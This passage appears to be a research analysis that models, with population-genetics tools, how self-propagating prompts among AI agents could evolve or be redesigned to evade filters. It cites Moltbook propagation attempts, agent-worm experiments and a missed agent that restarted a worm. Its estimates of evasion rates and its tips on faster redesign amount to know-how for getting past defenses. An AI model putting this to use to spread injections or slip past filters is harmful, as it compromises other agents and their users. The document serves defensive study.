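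Suppose a prompt keeps circulating at a steady rate among agents that have no filter. Other agents have one, and it stops the common version. The outbreak then produces lasting evasive variants at the rate

c × m × e × s

where c is the number of copies hosts make per day, m is the share of copies that hosts change, e is the share of those changes that get the prompt past the filter and leave it able to spread, and s is the chance that a new variant avoids early extinction. The average wait is 1 divided by this rate.

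Early extinction matters because a new variant starts in a single host. If each host carrying it infects an average of 1.2 others, with a Poisson distribution, the first host infects nobody 30 percent of the time. Other variants die out a few hops later, and only 31 percent last. Fewer would last if a small number of hosts did most of the infecting. With the same average but a more uneven, geometric distribution, the share that lasts falls to 17 percent.

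This example assumes that a prompt is copied 10,000 times a day and that hosts change 10 percent of the copies, about the share that people edited in one popular Facebook text. If one change in 100,000 evades the filter, the average wait for a lasting variant is about 319 days. If one in 1,000 does, the average is 3.2 days. The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. In the slower case, a lasting variant has a 9 percent chance of appearing within 30 days.

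### How long an author takes

Suppose an author needs three days to notice the block, then tests one draft every five minutes, and one draft in 100 works. On average, the author needs 100 tests, which take a little over eight hours, so the redesign takes about 3.3 days in total.

| Share of changes that evade | Average wait for a lasting variant | Chance that it appears before the author's new version |
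|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7 hours | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 days | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32 days | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 319 days | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.7 years | 0.1% |

The average wait for an evasive variant equals the average time to redesign the prompt when about one change in 1,050 evades the defense. The result therefore depends mostly on e, which is the hardest number to estimate because it varies widely between defenses. When coding agents copied planted skills under new names, a blocklist of the old names caught none of the copies. Against a defense like that, e is close to 1, and the modeled outbreak would produce a lasting evasive variant in about five minutes. Against the warning in the virus chain, e may be zero, since more than 150 deliberately written prompts failed to spread past it.

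How quickly an author would redesign the prompt is also uncertain. The makers of the Stration worm released new versions as often as every half hour, and a prompt's copies could match that pace only if about 15 percent of their changes evaded the defense. Version C of the Conficker worm began to spread about three weeks after Microsoft announced the coalition to block the worm's domains. To match that delay, only one change in 6,300 would need to evade the defense.

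The author's success rate matters even more. If only one draft in 10,000 works, testing takes 35 days on average and the whole redesign takes 38. At one in 100,000, the redesign takes 350 days, slightly longer than the copies take at the same rate. The author tests 288 drafts a day while the hosts change 1,000 copies, so the author's advantage depends on writing better versions. The failed search against the warning was too small to rule out the 1 percent success rate used here.

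A draft can also pass a short test by luck, so Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed their best prompts over five hops, usually with 20 sessions per hop. This usually took 100 sessions, compared with six in their quick test. At the pace assumed here, the longer test would add less than an hour and a half, far less than the three days the author spends unaware of the block.

### When every agent has the filter

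If every agent gets the filter on the same day, the prompt may begin to die out, and it survives only if an evasive variant appears before the last copy disappears. Biologists call this kind of survival evolutionary rescue. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, modeled it for a population headed for extinction after a sudden change in its environment. They had conservation in mind, but point out that the same mathematics describes bacteria in a patient who has just started antibiotics.

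Suppose 10,000 hosts carry the prompt when the filter arrives, and each infected host then infects 0.5 new hosts on average. This produces 5,000 new copies at the first hop, 2,500 at the second and about 10,000 in total before the outbreak ends. With the same inputs as before, the chance that a lasting evasive variant arises among these copies is 0.3 percent if one change in 100,000 evades the filter, and 27 percent if one in 1,000 does.

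These figures assume that new hosts change the text when they save it, after it has passed the filter. If senders change the text instead, an evasive rewording can also get copies past the filter that it would have stopped. The chances then rise to about 0.8 and 53 percent.

Orr and Unckless expect about N₀u/r rescuing mutants before extinction, where N₀ is the initial population, r is the fraction by which it shrinks each generation, and u is the rate at which rescuing mutations arise. Most of these mutants die out by chance. Halving the size of the outbreak halves their expected number, while weakening the filter greatly increases it. If each host still infects 0.9 others, the outbreak makes another 90,000 copies before it ends, and the chances of rescue rise from 0.3 and 27 percent to 2.8 and 94 percent.

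Orr and Unckless also find that a rescuing mutation is more likely to arise early than late, because a shrinking population produces fewer new mutants each generation. In the example where each infected host infects an average of 0.5 others, hosts make half of all further copies at the first hop and 97 percent within the first five.

Rescue can also come from an evasive variant that was circulating before the filter arrived. A single such copy would have a 31 percent chance of lasting, about a hundred times the chance of rescue by new changes in the slow case. Existing variants are the more likely source of rescue when their share of the population exceeds u/r. For the outbreak of 10,000 hosts, that threshold is 0.02 copies in the slow case and two in the fast case.

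Such copies are more likely to exist if evasion did little to slow their spread before the filter arrived. An evasive version might spread more slowly because it is longer or less persuasive than the common one. If evasion reduced the rate of spread by 10 percent, the 10,000 hosts would include an average of 0.1 evasive copies in the slow case and ten in the fast one. Rescue from existing copies would have at most about a 3 percent chance in the slow case but would be very likely in the fast one. In Orr and Unckless's model, existing variants matter more than new ones as long as their earlier disadvantage was smaller than r. A strong filter makes r large, so what happens after it arrives depends mainly on which variants already existed.

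A rescued population first shrinks and then recovers. Orr and Unckless show that a variant known to have survived behaves as if it had started with extra copies, because survivors tend to be the variants that happened to multiply faster than average in their first few generations. In the example, one surviving evasive copy counts as about three. The outbreak falls from 10,000 hosts to about 29 by the eleventh hop and returns to 10,000 around the 44th, so a defender could easily think it was over in between.

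An author can speed up the recovery by releasing a new version to 50 agents. If it is equally infectious, the outbreak would reach 10,000 hosts in about 29 hops, with almost no risk of early extinction. More importantly, an author who has kept the text can start another outbreak months after the last circulating copy has disappeared. In Orr and Unckless's model, by contrast, a threatened population can only adapt or go extinct.

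The model also assumes that the environment stays fixed after the sudden change. But defenders can update a filter while the outbreak is shrinking, and the update might stop the variant that would have rescued the outbreak.

### Partial coverage

Companies are unlikely to install a filter everywhere at once. In *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018) found that a pathogen is most likely to establish itself by evolving when an intermediate share of hosts is resistant.

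This happens because higher coverage gives an evasive variant a larger advantage but leaves fewer chances for one to appear. Suppose each host would infect 2.5 others if no agent had the filter, and evasive versions spread 20 percent less well than the common version, so that each of their hosts infects 2.0. With the filter on 20 percent of agents, each host of the common version also infects 2.0, and evasion brings no advantage. At 90 percent coverage, each host of the common version infects only 0.25 others, so an evasive version spreads eight times as well. But 100 hosts of the common version would then make only about 33 more copies before the outbreak ended, compared with 300 at 70 percent coverage and 1,900 at 62 percent.

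In Chabas and colleagues' model, the peak usually occurs at the lowest coverage that would stop the common version. That coverage is 1 − 1/R (60 percent in the example), where R is the number of new infections each infected host causes when no hosts are resistant. The peak applies only to the early period, when chance can still end an outbreak. Once an outbreak is large, the model predicts that evasive variants are most likely to appear at lower coverage, because so many copies are circulating.

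The researchers tested the prediction on bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Some of the bacteria carried a piece of the phage's DNA that made them fully resistant unless the phage mutated in the matching part of its own DNA. The researchers mixed resistant and susceptible bacteria, varying the resistant share in steps of 10 percentage points, and added about 300 phages to each mixture. Phages that could infect the resistant bacteria appeared most often when that share was intermediate, and a second pair of species gave very similar results.

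The experiment also found an escape rate of about 2.8 mutations per ten million replications. The slow case above assumes a rate nearly four times as high, at one evasive copy in a million. The rate for prompts could easily be even higher, because hosts copy text far less accurately than phages copy their DNA.

The effect of coverage also depends on which agents contact each other. Agents at companies without the filter may mostly contact one another. If 40 percent of a host's attempts always went to agents without the filter and the rest went to agents at random, the common version in the example could persist at any coverage below 100 percent. Evasion would then contribute less to the outbreak, since the prompt could persist without it.

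Vaccination models give similar results. Gog, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine escape in a heterogeneous population*, measured the pressure toward vaccine escape by multiplying the number of cases by the share that occur in vaccinated people. Without vaccination the share is zero, and with enough vaccination there are few cases, so the pressure can peak at an intermediate level of vaccination. In this model, unlike in the case of the resistant bacteria, vaccinated people can still catch the original virus, just as a filter may let through some copies of the common version of a prompt. Gog and colleagues call their measure extremely simple and are not sure it is the best one.

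In their model, it is also more effective to protect the agents with the most contacts first, because they are both more likely to catch the prompt and more likely to pass it on. If half the agents have twice as many contacts as the rest, blocking the prompt completely in that half would cut the spread by 80 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other half.

An author has the most reason to redesign the prompt when nearly all agents use a filter, and doesn't need a large outbreak to produce new versions. As the filter spreads from most agents to nearly all of them, an evasive version therefore becomes more likely to come from an author rather than from surviving copies.

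### Evasion that needs several changes

These estimates all assume that a single change is enough. If the prompt needs two changes and neither helps alone, their rates multiply, as *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* assumes for a virus's escape mutations. With two filters, each evaded by one change in 1,000, the average wait would rise from 3.2 days to 8.7 years.

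The calculation is less favorable to defenders if the changes can occur one at a time. If a tenth of the circulating copies already had the first change because it did no harm, the wait for the second would be about 32 days. If the first change made the prompt worse at spreading, few copies would be available to acquire the second. Biologists call this a fitness valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* describes a competing path, a single mutation that helps immediately but less than the pair would. Similarly, a prompt could gain a modest improvement, such as a friendlier opening, and never acquire the two changes needed to get past both filters.

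Whether a single change helps a prompt spread depends on how companies arrange their defenses. If some agents have one filter and some have another, a prompt that gets past either can infect more agents than before. Chabas and colleagues modeled resistance divided this way and found that adding more types always made a pathogen less likely to establish itself, although each new type also added another mutation that could help it. If every agent has both filters, getting past only one doesn't let the prompt infect more agents. Layering the filters should therefore hold back selection for evasive variants more than dividing them among agents, as long as no single change gets past both.

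That condition may not hold, because a host that paraphrases a whole message can remove the phrases both filters look for in a single step. Two filters that examine wording may therefore protect less than one such filter combined with a limit on what agents can do.

The time an author needs depends on whether a test shows which filter stopped the prompt. Suppose there are two filters and one draft in 100 passes each. If a test shows which filter stopped the draft, the author can solve the two problems separately in about 200 tests, which take 17 hours and bring the total to 3.7 days. If a test shows only whether the draft passed both filters, the author needs about 10,000 tests and 38 days, so hiding which filter stopped a draft would delay this author by more than a month.

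### Faster revision by AI systems

Using AI systems to test drafts faster than people can may not save an author much time, because most of the delay comes before the author notices the block. In the model, tests ten times as fast would cut the total from 80 hours to 73. A program that checked every hour whether copies were still arriving would save far more time. With both improvements, the redesign could take less than two hours.

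Testing speed matters more against harder defenses. When only one draft in 10,000 works, a hundred AI agents testing in parallel would reduce 35 days of testing to about eight hours. Agents that share what they learn might need fewer tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes agents that share notes while searching for injections that evade defenses, and finds that more capable models work together better. The paper studied ordinary injections, which do not have to spread.

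*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched for prompts able to spread over several hops. The agent examined failed runs to find where the spread had stopped, and it kept a log so that later sessions could build on earlier ones. The success rate of such a search should rise with experience, but the model fixes it at 1 percent. People oversaw the search and set no limit on its length, so it is weak evidence of how fast such a search can be.

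More drafts help less if they resemble one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 presented the prompt as a protocol in 85 percent of its fresh drafts and in 93 percent of those that later scored well, even though their procedure favored variety. If a defense reacts to something that a model nearly always writes, more drafts from that model may fail for the same reason, and an author may do better to switch models than to run more tests.

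AI revision could also shorten the wait for an evasive copy. If hosts tried to get the prompt past the filter and succeeded as often as the author, one changed copy in 100 would be evasive. The average wait would then be 7.7 hours, and a new version would probably be spreading before the author knew of the block. But the hosts would have to learn about the filter and want to get past it. In the virus chain, many hosts that met a warned agent deleted the prompt.

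## Telling selection from design in the record

Suppose a company finds that 1 percent of a prompt's copies could get past its filter on Monday and 20 percent could on Tuesday. Selection among copies, guided variation and deliberate redesign could each produce this increase. To tell which one did, the company needs to know whether each new copy came from an earlier copy and, if so, which one.

### Dividing a rise among its causes

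In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits a change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to what happens during copying. Let z be 1 for a copy that can evade the filter and 0 for one that can't, so that the average of z is the evasive share. If w is the number of descendants a copy leaves, the share changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

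where bars mark averages and the Δz on the right is the average difference between a copy and its descendants. The covariance is positive when evasive copies leave more descendants than other copies. The transmission term, E(w Δz)/w̄, is positive when descendants evade the filter more often than the copies they came from. *The Price Equation* (2015), a short derivation that allows for nonbiological processes, condenses this to "Evolution = Selection + Transmission Bias".

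Suppose that 10 of 1,000 copies can evade the filter. Each of the 10 leaves two descendants, while the other 990 leave 0.5 on average. The next generation has 20 evasive copies and 495 others, so selection has raised the evasive share from 1 percent to 3.9 percent. If hosts also alter five of the 495 so that they evade the filter, the share becomes 4.9 percent. The covariance term accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the rise and the transmission term for 1.0.

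Now the author releases 100 new evasive copies, and the share jumps to 20.3 percent. Price's equation has no place for these copies because it assumes that every descendant has an ancestor in the earlier population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, allow any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, which lets them include migrants. In simplified notation, their equation is

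Δz̄ = Cov(d, z) + E(Δz) − Cov(a, z′)

where d is the number of descendants of each earlier copy and a is the number of ancestors of each later copy, both divided by their averages. E(Δz) is the average change from ancestor to descendant, and z′ is the value of z in the later population. If every later copy has exactly one ancestor, a never varies, its covariance is zero, and Price's equation returns. In the example, the 100 newcomers have no ancestors and all of them evade the filter, so the covariance between ancestry and evasion is negative. Subtracting it adds 15.5 percentage points, which is the author's contribution.

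The division depends on the order of the steps. Counting the author's copies before the hosts' changes would credit the author with 15.6 points and the hosts with 0.8, a trivial change here. The timing of the release matters much more. If the author releases the 100 copies before the filter acts, and they reproduce like the other evasive copies, the release raises the share from 1 to 10 percent and selection then raises it to 31 percent. Selection then accounts for most of the rise, even though the author did the same work.

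Starting the count late has a similar effect. In the original example, one more day of filtering at the same rates would raise the share from 20 to 51 percent. The equation counts that entire increase as selection, even though four in five of the evasive copies descend from texts the author wrote the day before.

The equation also doesn't separate some causes. The transmission term is the same whether hosts altered the five copies to get them past the filter or to make them shorter. The covariance can reflect luck as well as an advantage. If evasion made no difference and descendant counts followed a Poisson distribution, the 10 evasive copies would still have about a 3 percent chance of leaving 10 or more descendants, enough to double their share. The biologist Andy Gardner considers the equation useful mainly as a general theory of selection and only secondarily for predicting change.

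None of these calculations is possible from percentages alone. Selection could have produced the whole rise to 20.3 percent if evasive copies had left about 25 times as many descendants as the others, instead of four times as many. Only a record of which copy each one came from could rule out that possibility.

### Traces in the texts and the traffic

If selection among copies produced the evasion, most evasive copies should descend from a few earlier ones through a series of small changes, and many side branches should have died out. Evasive copies should spread faster than other copies where agents use the filter, but not elsewhere. They should also share harmless quirks, such as a misspelling or an odd name, because copies inherit these along with the changes that get them past the filter.

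Guided variation should show up as a difference between the text a host received and the text it sent. Several hosts may make similar changes independently, especially after refusals, so the evasive copies need not share a recent ancestor. An investigator would need the hosts' files to detect guided variation, because public messages alone may not show which text a host started from.

A redesigned prompt should appear suddenly, with several changes that work together and no intermediate versions in circulation. Conficker's third version, for example, introduced a longer list of domains and repaired cryptography at the same time. The account that sends the new prompt may show no sign of having received the earlier one.

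All of these traces can mislead. Intermediate versions may have existed in messages that nobody kept. A capable host can rewrite a whole prompt in one step, and an author can change one word or release the new version through an infected agent. Agents can also behave alike without copying anything. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how one compromised trading agent could lower a price by selling, and other agents would then sell for correct reasons of their own. Someone who looked only at the sales might mistake this for a spreading instruction.

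Another useful check is whether a text's other hosts keep spreading it after the most active accounts stop, as they should if it spreads by itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), from a Toronto-led team, describes an accidental demonstration. In one run, the researchers had mistakenly packaged a file containing the test network's passwords with the worm, which spread quickly. After 80 hours they shut down the running agents but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

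### Attempts on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such traces in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts dated up to 18 March 2026. They removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which left 0.7 million posts. A keyword search for requests such as those to repost or change an agent's instructions reduced these to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified about 2,000 of them, from about 400 authors, as apparent attempts at self-propagation.

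The researchers next looked for posts that shared links, unusual names, ten-word sequences or a similar overall meaning. In several clusters that at first looked like successful outbreaks, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts.

The clearest case was an invitation to post in the site's m/askmoltys section. It asked agents to remember the request and attach the full invitation to their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at matching, regular intervals produced the great majority of the posts containing the invitation, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think one person probably ran them all. Some other agents complied, but they soon stopped posting the invitation after the seven accounts did, and the researchers found no evidence that these agents had spread it to others.

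A few second hops could still have happened. If 100 posts from the seven accounts had led to 10 posts by other agents, and those had led to one more, that last post would be easy to miss. But at that rate, each post would have led to about 0.1 new posts on average, far too few for the prompt to keep spreading without the seven accounts.

The researchers found one partial exception, a mock religion called Crustafarianism. One account wrote most of its posts, but others kept posting for a while after that account slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's text, so its spread did not depend on agents copying the text accurately. Yet fewer than 10 of the posts containing the command came from other agents. The religion was popular among people online, and some of them may have told their agents about it.

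The search started from explicit language about spreading, so it was most likely to miss prompts whose wording had become subtler, a change that selection might favor. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the analysis rough. It is fairly good evidence that blatant attempts did not sustain themselves on Moltbook, and weaker evidence about anything less obvious. It also provides little evidence about how prompts get past defenses, because selection can hardly act on a text that stops spreading after one hop.

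### Who started the popular themes

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated whether people were behind Moltbook's most famous content. Agents running on OpenClaw wake on a schedule, at most once every four hours on Moltbook. Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An agent that posted every four hours would score close to 0. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting alone and a score above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it.

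Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent scored below 0.5 and 55 percent above 1. Li found the first account to mention each of six themes that had attracted attention, including Crustafarianism, AI consciousness and hostility to humans. Three of these accounts posted irregularly, and none was clearly autonomous by this measure. Crustafarianism's share of content also fell, from 0.51 percent before the site went offline to 0.18 percent after it reopened.

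This agrees with the finding that a few accounts drove most attempts at self-propagation, but the timing method could misclassify accounts in both directions. The seven m/askmoltys accounts posted at regular intervals and probably had a single human operator, so Li's measure could have classed them as autonomous. An agent might also post irregularly for reasons unrelated to its owner. Li had no accounts of known status to check the method against.

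Li relies on the site's reopening, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 88 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular histories, which Li takes as confirmation. But Li also reports that regular accounts surged over the next few days, and explains this by saying they had resumed before human operators returned. The two explanations can't both be right. The length of the outage is also unclear, because Li gives it as 44 hours but lists closing and reopening times about 68 hours apart. Li says the work took less than three weeks and may contain errors.

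Even with a better timing method, tracing a text to the first account that posted it would not always identify its author. Li cites reports that Moltbook's database was open to anyone before the shutdown and that a person could post as any agent.

Researchers also disagree about whether Moltbook's agents changed what they wrote in response to feedback, as guided variation would require. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback did not lead agents to improve their posts and that direct interaction did not make them more alike. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted toward the kinds of content that received upvotes. These findings concern ordinary posts, though an agent that adjusts its posts to get upvotes might also learn to reword a prompt that others reject.

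Better documented cases of agent-to-agent spread come from laboratories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks that crossed three hops in isolated tests of three agent frameworks, without human help after the first message. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026) cites Morris II and two other experiments as examples of agent worms, including Agent Smith, which used a single image to infect nearly all agents in a simulated population of up to a million. Researchers started all of these outbreaks, so the experiments can't show how often evasive versions arise without an author.

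### Themes that recur without a common ancestor

Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the same themes, such as resonance, persistence and networks of "nodes", recurred in the prompts from their breeding procedure. Selection may have favored these themes because they helped prompts spread. To check, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write ten fresh drafts for each belief or action they studied, and compared these with drafts that had scored well during breeding.

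| Theme | Fresh drafts | High-scoring bred drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 86% | 79% |
| Protocols | 85% | 93% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |
| Invented technical language | 36% | 45% |
| Resonance, waves or mirrors | 29% | 22% |

Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, which suggests they came from Kimi, the model that wrote the drafts. When the researchers gave the same task to five other models, four also used many of the themes, and only Llama 3.3 mostly avoided them. The wording of the request also had an effect. When the researchers removed wording that might have suggested the themes, the share of Kimi's drafts that mentioned consciousness or persistence fell to 53 percent.

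The themes may still have helped the prompts spread. Rewriting prompts to remove them usually reduced spread, particularly for harmful beliefs, though some prompts still spread well and one spread better. A feature can therefore help prompts spread and be common among them without selection having made it common.

Mentions of convergence are the exception, dropping from 50 to 14 percent. Drafts that mentioned it may have scored worse, or Kimi may have tended to remove it when revising. The bred drafts had been through both revision and selection, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. The selection was also among drafts rather than circulating copies.

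Shared themes are poor evidence that the prompts in an outbreak have a common ancestor. Two authors who ask language models for a self-propagating prompt may both get texts about persistence and protocols without having seen each other's work. They would be much less likely to end up with the same misspelling or arbitrary name independently.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The 20-hop runs of the virus chain came close to a direct test, but they had no added defense. A decisive experiment would let a prompt spread through a sealed network in which some agents have a filter. The filter would stay the same, and nobody outside the network would revise the prompt. Researchers would save every text each agent received, stored and sent, so they could identify the parent of every copy.

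An experiment testing whether a filter selects for evasive prompts would need at least two controls. In the first, the same hosts would spread the same prompt without a filter. If evasive versions became equally common, the filter could not be the reason. In the second, the filter would be in place, but software would copy the prompt exactly. If every copy started as the same blocked version, the evasive share should stay at zero. If 1 percent of the starting copies could evade the filter, that share should rise, which would confirm that the filter can select.

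Researchers could use the conditions for natural selection that Godfrey-Smith discusses to decide what to measure. They would test each version of the prompt against the filter in fresh sessions, compare it with its parent, and count its descendants. With those numbers, they could use Price's equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes made during copying.

Researchers would also have to find out whether hosts were trying to evade the filter. The best time to test a changed version is when it first appears, before the filter has removed anything. If hosts change the text without regard to the filter, evasive changes should be equally common in networks with and without it. If they are more common where hosts encounter the filter, the hosts are probably responding to it. Repeating the run with a filter that blocks messages silently would show whether that response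 depends on hosts being told that a message was refused.

The main obstacle is size, since each 20-hop run had only 400 sessions. If hosts change 10 percent of copies and one change in 1,000 evades the filter, 400 copies would contain an average of 0.04 new evasive versions. The researchers would need 10,000 copies to expect one, and they would need many separate networks because a single version could succeed in one network by luck. With a weaker filter that one change in 100 evades, they would need only 1,000 copies per expected evasive version. But a positive result would then apply only to filters about that weak, so they would have to repeat the experiment with stronger filters to find where selection can no longer produce evasion.
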